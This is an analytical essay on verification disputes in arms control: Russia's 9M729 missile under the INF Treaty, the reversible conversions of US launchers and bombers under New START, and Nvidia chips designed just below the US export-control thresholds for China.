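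A flight of 480 km proves little about a cruise missile's maximum range, because the missile can end its flight with fuel left. The flight also does not refute the American claim, which was about earlier flights from a different launcher.

On 23 January 2019 the Russian military invited foreign attachés and journalists to an exhibition hall near Moscow and showed them the 9M729's canister. Officers said the missile was slightly longer than the 9M728, also known as the R-500, because it had a larger warhead and a new guidance system. They said the extra length did not add range. American and NATO officials stayed away and called the event a publicity exercise.

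The United States objected that inspectors could not tell from a stationary canister how far a missile flies. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's senior arms control official, had already said that inspecting the missile itself would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel". The objection holds for a closed canister, but an engineer who measured the fuel tank of an opened missile and knew its engine could make a fair estimate of the range.

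Even a thorough inspection could not have shown that the missile on display was the same as those flown in the tests. Russia could have built a version with a smaller fuel tank to exhibit. The United States also considered the question settled, because it had concluded that the 9M729 had flown well over 500 km. If it had, the type rule in Article VII(2) covered every missile of that type, including any that Russia exhibited. Washington therefore demanded that Russia destroy the missiles, their launchers and the supporting equipment. But a proper technical examination would have been more useful than the two sides' statements to governments and citizens without access to American intelligence.

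### Use against Ukraine

Stronger public evidence came from the war in Ukraine. In October 2025 the Ukrainian foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had been attacking his country with the 9M729. According to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), a second Ukrainian official said Russia had launched the missile 23 times since 21 August, and twice in 2022. A military source said that one missile, fired on 5 October, had flown more than 1,200 km.

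That day a Russian attack hit a house in Lapaiivka, a village in western Ukraine more than 600 km from Russian territory, and killed four people. Reuters examined photographs of the debris, in which two fragments were marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, studied the photographs with other analysts and said the engine and a tube of cabling were consistent with what he expected of the missile. The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* reports that the Kremlin referred questions to the Defence Ministry, which did not answer them.

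The distances come from one side in a war. Even so, if the fragments are genuine and Russia launched the missile from its own territory, the place where they landed rules out a 480 km limit for the missile used that day. The wreckage does not show when the missile acquired its range. The Treaty had ended six years earlier, and Russia could legally have enlarged the fuel tank since then. But it would be quite a coincidence if engineers had turned a compliant missile into the weapon Washington had been describing since 2014. The attacks make the American accusation considerably more credible, but they do not prove what Russia tested at Kapustin Yar.

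### The Special Verification Commission

The Treaty's forum for disputes of this kind was the Special Verification Commission (SVC). Under Article XIII, in the Reagan Library's copy, the parties agreed to meet there whenever either asked, to "resolve questions relating to compliance" and agree on measures to make the Treaty work better. The article did not provide for a vote, an independent chair or a deadline, so the process went no further if the two delegations disagreed.

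The Commission first met in Geneva in June 1988 and spent its early years on practical matters. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the two chief delegates took turns presiding and could send technical questions to working groups of experts. Their main product was a December 1989 agreement with six annexes, which covered such things as inspectors' equipment, housing and meals. The delegates worked in confidence. This presumably made compromise easier, but it also kept outsiders from judging who was being unreasonable.

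These arrangements suited two governments that wanted the same result and needed to settle the details. DeSutter told Congress that Moscow had often changed a practice after Washington complained, without ever admitting a violation. A private forum works well for such quiet corrections. With the 9M729, however, Russia would have had to admit that it had a new weapon and then scrap it.

Inspectors might have supplied the facts that the delegates lacked, but the right to inspect had expired. Article XI gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. According to the Arms Control Association, the parties signed an agreement in December 2000 on winding down the inspections, including those at factory gates, and the inspections ended on 31 May 2001. After that, the parties relied on satellites and other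 remote monitoring.

Longer inspection rights would have had limited value, because a useful inspection of the 9M729 would have needed rights that the Treaty had never granted. The short-notice visits covered only sites that the parties had listed, and they excluded missile factories. The gate inspections applied to plants that assembled certain ballistic missiles, so a cruise missile programme could have gone on elsewhere. Inspectors at a listed base might have found a 9M729 launcher, but not in the years when the missile existed only at a test site and a design bureau.

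The two governments discussed the missile repeatedly, to little effect. In September 2014 American and Russian officials met outside the Special Verification Commission (SVC). The State Department called the meeting a "useful exchange of views" that had not removed its concerns, and Russia complained that the Americans had produced no details. In October 2016 the United States asked for a session of the SVC, the first in thirteen years, and the delegations met that November. Each raised its own accusations, and neither changed its position. They met again from 12 to 14 December 2017 and agreed that the Treaty still played an important role in international security, but they reached no agreement about the missile.

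Coats believed that Russia kept asking for more information partly to find out how the United States had detected the tests. If so, releasing evidence detailed enough to embarrass Moscow might also have helped it hide its next programme. The United States showed more to its allies. Alexander Vershbow, a former deputy head of NATO, testified in 2019 that the allies had seen the evidence and did not believe Russia's countercharges. The allies were not neutral, but some badly wanted to keep the Treaty and so had reason to look for weaknesses in the American case.

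### The withdrawal

At first the Trump administration kept pressing Russia while staying in the Treaty. In December 2017 it announced economic measures against the missile's makers and began research, which the Treaty allowed, on an American equivalent. On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave. His reasons were that Russia had violated the Treaty and that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same missiles.

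On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in "material breach" and gave it 60 days to comply. A last meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019 failed. On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice that Article XV required, and Russia suspended its own obligations the same day. The Treaty ended on 2 August.

Some Russian scholars regard the 9M729 as a pretext for the American withdrawal from the Treaty. Chekov (2024), in *Five Years without the INF Treaty*, argues that the main reason was China's growing missile force. He cites Trump's adviser John Bolton, who said the decision could change only if both Russia and China gave up the missiles. American admirals had also complained that the Treaty put them at a disadvantage in the Pacific.

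Chekov is probably right that China mattered a great deal to the decision to leave the Treaty. But the accusation came from an earlier administration that wanted to keep the Treaty and, according to DeSutter's hostile account, had spent years avoiding the subject. A government looking for a pretext would not usually behave that way. The accusation could also be sound even if there was a second reason for acting on it.

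The committee that heard DeSutter also heard arguments for staying in the Treaty. Richard Lugar, a former Republican senator who had managed arms control treaties in the Senate since 1987, thought it easier to expose and reverse Russian violations from inside the Treaty, and said that leaving would turn attention from Russia's conduct to America's. Vershbow thought the withdrawal legally justified but politically questionable. DeSutter answered that if the United States had stayed, it would have been the only party complying. She also rejected suspending the Treaty indefinitely, because Russia had suspended the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007 and never returned to it.

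### Whether Russia's complaints were sincere

American officials tended to treat Russia's three complaints as a diversion, and Coats called them "false counter-accusations". The oldest complaint does not fit the idea of a diversion very well. Russia was objecting to Hera in the SVC by 2000, more than a decade before anyone accused it over a cruise missile. On Coats's own timeline, work on the 9M729 had probably not started by then, so Russia could not have been diverting attention from it.

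Russia's objection to the target missiles may have been tactical, even though it came early. In 2000 Moscow was trying hard to stop the United States from building missile defences, and a legal objection would have helped that campaign whether or not Russian lawyers found it convincing. But Russia pressed the point in a confidential forum, where it could win no publicity, which makes it more likely that somebody in Moscow believed it.

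Either side could have called a meeting of the SVC, but neither did between 2003 and 2016, which suggests that the issue was not urgent. The Congressional Research Service found that Russia had raised at least one of its complaints through diplomatic channels in the years before 2014, and that it became much more insistent after the State Department published its charge. The complaint about the Mk-41 was newer than the one about Hera, because the United States adopted the plan to put Aegis on land only in 2009, but it fitted an older grievance. In 2007 Putin had threatened to leave the Treaty over an earlier plan for interceptors in Poland.

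Russia most likely had genuine objections that it was willing to leave unresolved, then revived them, along with a newer one about the Aegis Ashore launchers, when it needed a reply to the accusations about the 9M729.

A government that refuses to correct an alleged breach may be cheating deliberately, or it may think it has done nothing wrong. DeSutter considered refusal a safe sign that a breach was deliberate, because a country that had made an honest mistake would correct it once someone complained. The United States kept launching target missiles for years after Russia objected, because its lawyers considered them legal, yet her test would make Hera, one of those missiles, a deliberate violation.

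The 9M729 looks like a deliberate violation for other reasons, chiefly the concealment, but Russia also had a motive. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* traces Russia's interest in leaving the treaty to March 2005, when the site reported that Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov had sounded out his American counterpart about a withdrawal. In 2007 Ivanov told the next US defence secretary, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted missiles that the treaty banned to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. The same year, Russia proposed at the United Nations that other countries join the ban. The United States supported the idea in a joint statement, but no country signed up.

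Russia could have withdrawn openly on six months' notice, as the United States later did. Coats thought it preferred to keep the Americans bound by the ban while it built its own force in secret. In *Krasnoyarsk*, Krepon (2019) pointed to a large radar that the Soviet Union built deep inside Siberia in the 1980s as a possible precedent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. Moscow defended the radar for years before admitting in 1989 that it was a violation. Krepon noted that Russian officials similarly played down the 9M729 as a "technical" matter. The comparison is suggestive, but no Russian official has described how the decision on the missile was made.

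### Offers to trade access

Each side said its own hardware was harmless and the other's was not, and several people thought the two could exchange visits. Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, described how this might work in *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It* (2018), a year before the display near Moscow. He proposed that the SVC work out a procedure for showing the 9M729 to American technical experts. They would examine whatever determined its range, such as the size of the fuel tank, while Russia covered up the rest. In return, Russian experts would visit the Aegis Ashore sites, periodically if necessary, and open some of the launchers to see what was inside.

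The precedent Pifer cited was a dispute over underground nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited them to 150 kilotons, and in 1984 the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had "likely" exceeded the limit. In 1987 the two governments agreed that each would measure one of the other's explosions at the test site. The Americans buried a cable near the Soviet device and recorded how quickly the blast crushed the cable, which gave them a good estimate of the yield. The two sides then agreed on further checks, and the treaty came into force in December 1990.

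The parallel is encouraging but loose. The cable measured the quantity the treaty limited, during a real explosion, whereas measuring a fuel tank gives only an estimate of range, and only for the missile on display. Regular visits to Romania would at least have made a secret conversion there risky. Repeating the exhibition would have done less, because Russia could have kept a long-range 9M729 away from it every time.

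At the January 2019 meeting in Geneva, the Russian delegation made an offer much like Pifer's. Russia would exhibit the missile and show that it could not reach the forbidden ranges, and the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and repeated their demand that Russia destroy the missile. Accepting would have put the two accusations on an equal footing, which Washington had resisted from the start. Washington also had little reason to think that an exhibition designed by Russia would change its mind.

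A month later Vershbow suggested to Congress that the two countries give up only nuclear-armed missiles of this kind. Inspectors would check that neither side had deployed any, and Russians could visit the sites in Romania and Poland. The sides might also cap the number of conventional missiles. The proposal would have let Russia keep the 9M729 and so avoided the argument about its range. But the 9M729 can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, so inspectors would have had to check the warheads as well as count the missiles.

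Putin's offer of October 2020 avoided the question of range in another way. Liang reports that Putin proposed inspections to confirm that Russia had no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, in exchange for inspections of Aegis Ashore. Checking whether a missile is in a particular region is simpler than working out how far it can fly, but a country can move a mobile missile out before inspectors arrive and bring it back afterwards. NATO governments had already rejected the wider moratorium that the offer was part of, arguing that Russia had the missiles in service elsewhere.

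The two countries' positions were closest at the start of 2022. In December 2021, as its troops massed near Ukraine, Russia had proposed that neither country place such missiles abroad, or at home within reach of the other's territory. In January the United States replied that it was willing to discuss limits and transparency measures, which reportedly included inspections of the Aegis Ashore sites. Three years earlier, while the treaty was still in force, the United States had turned down much the same access, which it might have traded for access to the 9M729. Russia invaded Ukraine in February, and the United States broke off the talks.

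### The end of the moratorium

Under Putin's 2019 moratorium, Russia promised not to deploy the formerly banned missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO gave the promise little weight, and with reason, since by early 2019 the United States had told its allies that Russia had deployed four battalions of 9M729s. If Ukraine's count of two launches in 2022 is correct, Russia was also firing the missile in combat while it still claimed to be observing the moratorium.

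On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that the moratorium was over. In its statement, which Liang summarises, the ministry cited the Typhon launchers the US Army had taken to the Philippines and Australia, and a containerised naval launcher the US Navy had brought to the Danish island of Bornholm in 2023.

The Ministry also complained about HIMARS, a lorry-mounted rocket launcher. In October 2021 the US Army had used one to test a new missile, the PrSM, beyond its original design limit of 499 km. Russia said that under the INF Treaty's type rule this test would have brought every HIMARS under the ban. That is a fair reading of Article VII(7) if the missile reached 500 km, although the rule had not been in force since 2019. Under the Treaty, a single test could have banned hundreds of launchers that the Army and its allies had bought to fire much shorter-range rockets.

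The attacks on Ukraine that Reuters reported began 17 days after the announcement. By then Russia was also producing the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile it had first fired at Ukraine in November 2024, and Belarus was preparing to host it. Germany had asked to buy Typhon launchers, and the US Army was looking for another mobile launcher for the Tomahawk. No treaty has replaced the ban. The SVC lapsed with the ban, so Russia and the United States no longer have a dedicated forum for their accusations against each other.

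## New START: observable differences and the disputes that remained

The INF Treaty gave the United States no agreed way to show Russia that a launcher in Romania could not fire a Tomahawk. New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear forces, had detailed procedures for such problems. Both countries wanted to convert some old launchers and bombers to other uses, and each wanted proof that the other's converted hardware could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. Their negotiators had two decades of experience with earlier treaties to draw on, so New START is a fair test of whether better drafting prevents disputes over similar hardware.

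Observable differences prevented some disputes under New START. But from 2018, Russia complained that the United States had met the treaty's limits partly by reversibly disabling 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers.

From 5 February 2018, New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including empty launchers. The dispute was about the limit of 800. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the Obama administration prepared for the Senate, that limit was meant to make it harder for either side to "break out" of the treaty with launchers it had kept in reserve.

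### Differences that a satellite can see

The idea of exempting hardware because it looks different comes from the SALT II treaty of 1979. The American and Soviet air forces each used the same basic aircraft for several jobs. The Soviet Union, for example, had 31 Myasishchev tankers that were versions of a heavy bomber. SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type, so without an exemption the tankers would have used up part of the Soviet limit.

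Under SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), an aircraft did not count as a heavy bomber if it had "functionally related observable differences" which indicated that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The other side had to be able to verify the differences remotely, for example by satellite. The Soviet Union promised to give its 31 tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

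The difference had to affect what the aircraft could do, so a painted stripe would not be enough. A solid panel in place of the bomb-bay doors would be visible and would also prevent anyone from loading bombs, at least until someone cut it out.

SALT II accepted a weaker test for existing heavy bombers that did not carry long-range cruise missiles. Those bombers needed only some external difference from the ones that did. The US Air Force put a rounded fairing on its cruise-missile B-52Gs where the wing met the fuselage. Soviet analysts could count those aircraft in photographs, but the fairing did not affect whether a B-52G could carry the missiles.

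The negotiators dealt with some awkward cases by name. They exempted the Tu-142, a Soviet anti-submarine aircraft derived from a heavy bomber, and 177 disused American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles. But at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where Soviet single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles stood in similar silos, they counted every launcher under the tighter limit for multiple-warhead missiles.

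The INF Treaty's type rules for launchers closely resemble those in SALT II, but it had no equivalent of SALT II's exemption for hardware with visible differences. No published record seems to explain why. The negotiators probably expected few similar launchers to remain on land, since they were abolishing the missiles altogether. They did expect land launchers for testing naval missiles, and they required these to be distinguishable. They also had little reason to foresee an American missile-defence site in Romania, because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred both countries from basing defences against long-range missiles abroad. The United States left that treaty in 2002.

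New START again relied on visible differences but used a looser term, requiring nuclear bombers to be "distinguishable" from conventional bombers of the same type. According to the Obama administration's analysis, this covered all functional and external differences that satellites could observe or inspectors could see on a visit. A change inside an aircraft could therefore count, which made sense only because the treaty gave inspectors access.

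The rule worked well for the B-1B, because the United States was converting the entire fleet to conventional weapons. The United States had to exhibit a converted B-1B within a year so that Russia could record the distinguishing features. Once the last nuclear B-1B was gone, the type would leave the treaty, but Russia could still visit one of the two B-1B bases each year and examine up to three aircraft.

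### Article V(3) and the silos at Vandenberg

A silo built for an intercontinental missile can also hold a missile-defence interceptor, and the two uses may be hard to tell apart from above. By 2010 the United States had converted five intercontinental missile silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to hold interceptors. Russia could reasonably worry that the Americans might convert more and later put nuclear missiles back in them.

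Article V(3) of New START barred the United States and Russia from putting interceptors in launchers for intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles, and from putting those missiles in launchers for interceptors. The ban did not apply to silos converted for interceptors before the treaty was signed, which meant the five at Vandenberg.

The exception required the United States, within three years of the treaty's entry into force, to show Russia all five silos, demonstrate that they could not launch intercontinental missiles and record what distinguished them. Russia could then ask for one more exhibition to confirm that nobody had converted the silos back.

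The ban barely constrained the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* notes that the country never intended to use missile launchers for its interceptors in the way the ban prohibited. U.S. senators still needed reassurance, in *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, that the treaty contained no other limit on American missile defences.

Naming the silos seems to have worked. When Russia listed its objections to American compliance in 2018, it mentioned neither Vandenberg nor the four Ohio-class submarines that the United States had already converted to carry Tomahawks. The submarines also had their own agreed statement in the treaty. The United States had to exhibit each submarine once, and Russia could then make up to six inspections of the four. In both cases the negotiators knew exactly which items they were discussing, and Russia accepted the arrangements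 before it signed.

That approach is less useful for hardware that does not exist yet. The INF negotiators could not have named Aegis Ashore in 1987. A rule like Article V(3) would not have settled the Aegis Ashore dispute either. It would have forbidden the United States to put Tomahawks in an interceptor launcher, but Washington already said it was not doing that, and Russia's complaint was that it could.

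In a 2014 Arms Control Wonk article, Thomas Moore tried to use the Vandenberg exception against Russia's INF complaint about target missiles. He asked why Russia had agreed to exempt five silos that launched such missiles if it thought the missiles broke the INF Treaty. But Article V(3) of New START refers to silos for interceptors, not targets, so accepting the exemption did not commit Russia to any view about the Hera target missile.

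### 56 launch tubes and 41 bombers

The Moscow Times' *U.S. Plans Balanced Cuts to Nuclear Launchers* (2014) reports that in April 2014 American officials planned to meet the limits by disabling four launch tubes on each of 14 submarines, converting 30 B-52 bombers to conventional use and emptying 50 silos. An empty silo still counted towards the limit of 800, but a converted tube or bomber did not. This was a change from the 1991 START treaty, under which a missile launcher still counted after conversion, according to a Defense Department summary.

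Each submarine had 24 tubes for Trident II missiles, so the plan reduced the fleet's total from 336 to 280. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that the Navy had finished nine submarines by March 2017. That autumn, *New START Data* (Kristensen, 2017) reported that the United States had reached the limit of 800 for the first time. The Air Force eventually converted 41 B-52Hs, more than the officials had announced.

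U.S. government data for March 2019 give an American total of exactly 800. Counting the 56 converted tubes and 41 converted bombers would have raised it to 897. American compliance therefore depended on whether the conversions were valid.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reported in *New START controversies* (2018) that the Navy had removed the gas generators from the 56 tubes and bolted their covers shut. A gas generator provides the pressure that ejects a Trident from its tube before the missile's engine lights. The tubes themselves remained in place and were still large enough for a missile.

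Podvig had fewer details about the bombers. As he understood it, the main change was to the connection through which a B-52H's equipment arms a nuclear weapon. Inspectors can see that a socket is missing, but they have more difficulty confirming that the associated electronics are gone. Podvig assumed that the Air Force could reverse this change too, and remarked that no bomber conversion is truly irreversible.

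New START required the United States to hold an exhibition when it converted the first item of each type. For the submarines, it had to show Russia a converted tube and an unconverted one, so that inspectors would know what to look for. It then had to make each converted submarine available for inspection at its base for 30 days. Inspectors could examine converted tubes for as long as the treaty lasted. At bases with both nuclear and conventional B-52Hs, they could choose up to two converted aircraft to inspect per visit.

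When Russia announced in February 2018 that it had met the limits itself, it added that it could not confirm that the tubes and bombers were "incapable" of using nuclear weapons. An unsigned Russian letter to American lawmakers repeated the charge in January 2019. *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019) reports that the letter dated Russia's difficulty with the Trident tubes to 2015. There appears to be no public account of what the Russian inspectors saw or what else they asked to see.

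Russia also objected to four silos where American crews trained. The United States had reported them under the 1991 treaty as "silo training launchers" but now called them "training silos" and no longer reported them. New START counted only "full-scale" training launchers, and the United States argued that a replica unable to launch a missile was not full-scale. Podvig mostly agreed, though he thought the United States should demonstrate this. That would have been easy, since one of the bases had once offered the public a tour of its training silo.

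### Whether a conversion had to be permanent

Podvig gives the fullest public account of the American reply. The United States did not deny that it could restore the tubes, but said that New START did not explicitly require irreversible conversion and that Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes were still disabled.

Under New START's general rule, a conversion had to make the launcher "incapable" of launching its missiles, by a method whose results the other side could confirm. A more specific provision offered a choice of methods for submarine tubes. A country could narrow or shorten the tube until its smallest missile no longer fitted, remove the gas generator, or devise its own method.

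At first Podvig sided with Russia. He thought a tube that could take a missile again was just an empty launcher and should count towards the 800, and he suggested pouring concrete into it. A few days later he added the list of methods to his article and conceded that Russia's case might be weaker than he had thought, because removing the gas generator was on the list. One of his readers objected that concrete would upset the submarine's buoyancy, and also pointed out that the tubes for Russia's RSM-54 missile have no gas generators, so it was unclear what Russia would have to remove from them.

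Other parts of New START support the American reading. Its procedures for the Vandenberg silos and the B-52Hs let inspectors confirm that nobody had "reconverted" them, a check that would have had little point if conversions had to be permanent. The treaty also dealt separately with elimination, which was the permanent option.

The purpose of the 800 limit supports Russia's position. The limit was supposed to restrain reserves such as a disabled tube on a working submarine, with a gas generator in a warehouse. The March 2019 data also list 239 Trident missiles outside launchers, so the Navy would not have had to build any to fill the tubes.

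Even so, the military stakes were modest. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that one submarine returning from patrol in June 2017 had carried 88 warheads on 20 missiles, or about four per missile. A Trident II can carry eight. Fully loading those 20 missiles would have added 72 warheads, while reopening the submarine's four disabled tubes and filling them with fully loaded missiles would have added 32. Podvig likewise noted that the United States could add a great many warheads with or without the converted tubes.

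Based on the treaty's text, the United States had the better case for the Trident tubes. The B-52Hs are harder to judge without knowing exactly what the Air Force did to them. In either case, Russia was entitled to "confirm the results", but New START did not make clear what would happen if Russia inspected them and remained unconvinced.

### What the Bilateral Consultative Commission could do

Questions of this kind went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). The negotiators modelled it closely on the equivalent body under the 1991 treaty and also drew on experience with the INF Treaty's SVC. The BCC had to meet at least twice a year unless the two sides agreed otherwise, so it could not simply lapse for thirteen years as the SVC had. Either side could put any question on the agenda, and the proceedings were confidential.

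New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission had fairly broad powers. It could resolve questions about compliance and agree on further measures to make the treaty work better. It could also change the technical rules in the Protocol without a formal amendment, as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. The negotiators also specifically asked it to discuss what distinguished interceptors and their launchers from offensive missiles and their launchers, a subject the INF Treaty did not cover.

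The Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) could act only when both delegations agreed. If one country devised a new method of conversion and the other questioned it, the first had to explain and demonstrate the method in the BCC but could keep using it in the meantime. Podvig noted that the demonstration did not have to be convincing. Similarly, if one side thought the other had built a new kind of strategic arm, it could raise the matter, but the other could deploy the weapon while they talked.

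Article VIII was meant to prevent misunderstandings by requiring each country to take steps to reassure the other when its own actions might "lead to ambiguous situations". But the country taking the action decided whether the situation was ambiguous, so a government confident that it was complying had no duty under the article.

The parties needed either an outside judge or a compromise to settle the dispute over the Trident tubes. The BCC could not supply a judge, because neither government would have let outsiders rule on its nuclear forces. It did have the power to record a compromise. For instance, the United States could have offered to remove more parts from each tube, and the BCC could have recorded that as the agreed method. In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement that they "agreed to disagree", which would at least have stopped the issue from growing. Podvig reports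 that the statement fell through but cannot explain why.

### The complaint in the treaty's last years

By April 2018 a senior Russian diplomat, Vladimir Ermakov, was saying that Russia would discuss extending New START only when the United States returned to full compliance. But in February 2021 Russia agreed to extend the treaty for five years with the conversions unchanged, so it evidently did not think the issue was worth losing the treaty over. It continued to object to what it called the "unilateral exclusion" of the tubes and bombers, as Space War's *Russia publishes nuclear arms numbers, accuses US of misleading data* shows.

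The American reply relied on Russia's right to inspect, which was less secure than it seemed. New START allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Both countries stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to American inspectors, and the visits never resumed. The Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) also stopped meeting after Russia postponed a session planned for Cairo in November 2022.

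On 21 February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START but promised to keep to the numerical limits. A week later it stopped sending the required data and notifications, including those about conversions, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). Russia was largely responsible for losing its chance to check the tubes. Still, its original objection looks stronger in hindsight, because a safeguard that depends on inspections stops working when they end.

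An encyclopedia entry on *New START* gives the treaty's expiry date as 5 February 2026. The two governments had never settled the complaint, and the United States was then free to restore every tube and bomber. Congress had already prepared for this in a July 2025 budget law, which set aside $62 million to convert Ohio-class tubes to take additional missiles and barred the Pentagon from committing the money before March 2026. The funding confirms that the earlier conversions were reversible, but it does not show that they were unlawful while the treaty was in force.

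### Why reversibility stayed in dispute

Visible differences let each side sort the other's aircraft into nuclear and conventional ones. Naming the Vandenberg silos and the Tomahawk submarines prevented disputes over them. Exhibitions gave inspectors a baseline for later inspections. All of these measures helped establish an item's condition on the day of a visit, and Russia's published complaint did not allege that any launch tube held a missile.

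Russia objected that the United States could later restore the launchers. The missing gas generators on the submarines, like the missing Tomahawk controls at Aegis Ashore, disabled a launcher only until someone installed the missing part. Russia had far better access to the submarines than to the Aegis Ashore site in Romania, but the dispute was much the same. New START did not specify whether "incapable" meant unable to launch today or unable to launch without months in a shipyard.

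The negotiators could have counted any converted tube that a shipyard could restore within a set time, say six months. The 1991 treaty had used time limits for a related problem, the "rapid reload" of launchers, which it defined as refilling a silo in less than 12 hours or a mobile launcher in less than four. The two sides would probably have argued about how long restoration would take, but their engineers could have estimated it together, starting from a list of the parts removed and the time needed to reinstall them.

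## US chip export controls: products designed just below the limit

The disputes under New START concerned launchers and bombers that already existed. Chips change faster, and a manufacturer can release a new version within months of a new limit. Manufacturers have done this repeatedly since October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China. Experience with the American rules is the best existing record of how manufacturers design hardware to fall just below a threshold, but the rules are not a treaty. China never agreed to them, and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can rewrite them when it dislikes the result.

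### The 2022 thresholds and the A800

The thousands of chips that train a large model constantly exchange results, so it matters both how fast a chip calculates and how fast its interconnect, the links to other chips, can move data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a threshold for each. A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips and also scored at least 4,800 for speed. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits used to represent each number. A chip reached 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

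Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, only just met the rule's conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its interconnect runs at exactly 600 GB/s. The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to reduce just one of these figures. In November 2022 it announced the A800, a chip for Chinese customers that calculated as fast as the A100 but had a 400 GB/s interconnect. It later made the same change to the much faster H100 and sold the result as the H800.

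The rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the faster interconnect, so Nvidia could not sell a full-speed chip with a software lock. Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. The Bureau's wording settled the question of reversibility that New START had left open, at least for software changes.

The slower interconnect was a modest handicap. A year later the Bureau wrote that chips outside the controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers wrote to make better use of the slow links.

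### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the interconnect threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its China-specific chips around it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put two other measures in its place. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

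TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, so the formula has a factor of 2. In practice, TPP is the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the bit length, much like the score used in 2022.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that holds its circuits. The Bureau wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. Suppose a manufacturer cut the A100 design in half. Each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, but also half the A100's die area of 826 mm², so its density would still be 6.04. The area includes only logic dies made with modern "non-planar" transistors, so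 a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with an older process.

The 2023 rule has two categories of controlled chip:

- Category 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- Category 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

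Chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres are outside both categories if their TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or more they are controlled, but the rule let exporters use a lighter procedure, notifying the Bureau and shipping if it did not object within 25 days. Data-centre chips in the weaker category, 3A090.b, qualified for the same procedure. This is why CSET can write that the rule covers high-performing gaming chips while Baker McKenzie, a law firm, writes that it excludes some of them.

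### The RTX 4090, the RTX 4090D and the H20

The table applies these formulas to three Nvidia products. The speeds are for 16-bit operations and exclude "sparsity", a technique that doubles the advertised speed by skipping zeros, because the rule does not count it. Nvidia's headline figure for the RTX 4090, 1,321 trillion operations per second, is for 8-bit operations with sparsity, so the card's TPP is half that figure multiplied by eight.

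| Product | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Nearest TPP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.68 | 4,800 (10.1% above) |
| RTX 4090D | 294.2 | 4,707 | 609 | 7.73 | 4,800 (1.9% below) |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | 2,400 (1.3% below) |

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for gamers. Its TPP was too high for the exclusion, and Nvidia stopped selling it in China. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D there, with the same die but 114 working processor blocks instead of 128.

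That brought the TPP below 4,800 but left the density well above 5.92. If the RTX 4090D counted as a data-centre product, it would be in the stricter category, 3A090.a. Its legal status therefore depends entirely on what Nvidia designed and marketed it for. Nvidia uses the same die design in the L40S, which it sells for data centres.

The H20 is a data-centre product, so it had to meet the rule's numerical limits. Because its density is above 1.6, its TPP had to stay below 2,400. Its density also had to stay below 3.2, which at a TPP of 2,368 requires a die larger than 740 mm². Nvidia used the H100's large die and disabled many of its processor blocks, which still count towards the die area under the rule.

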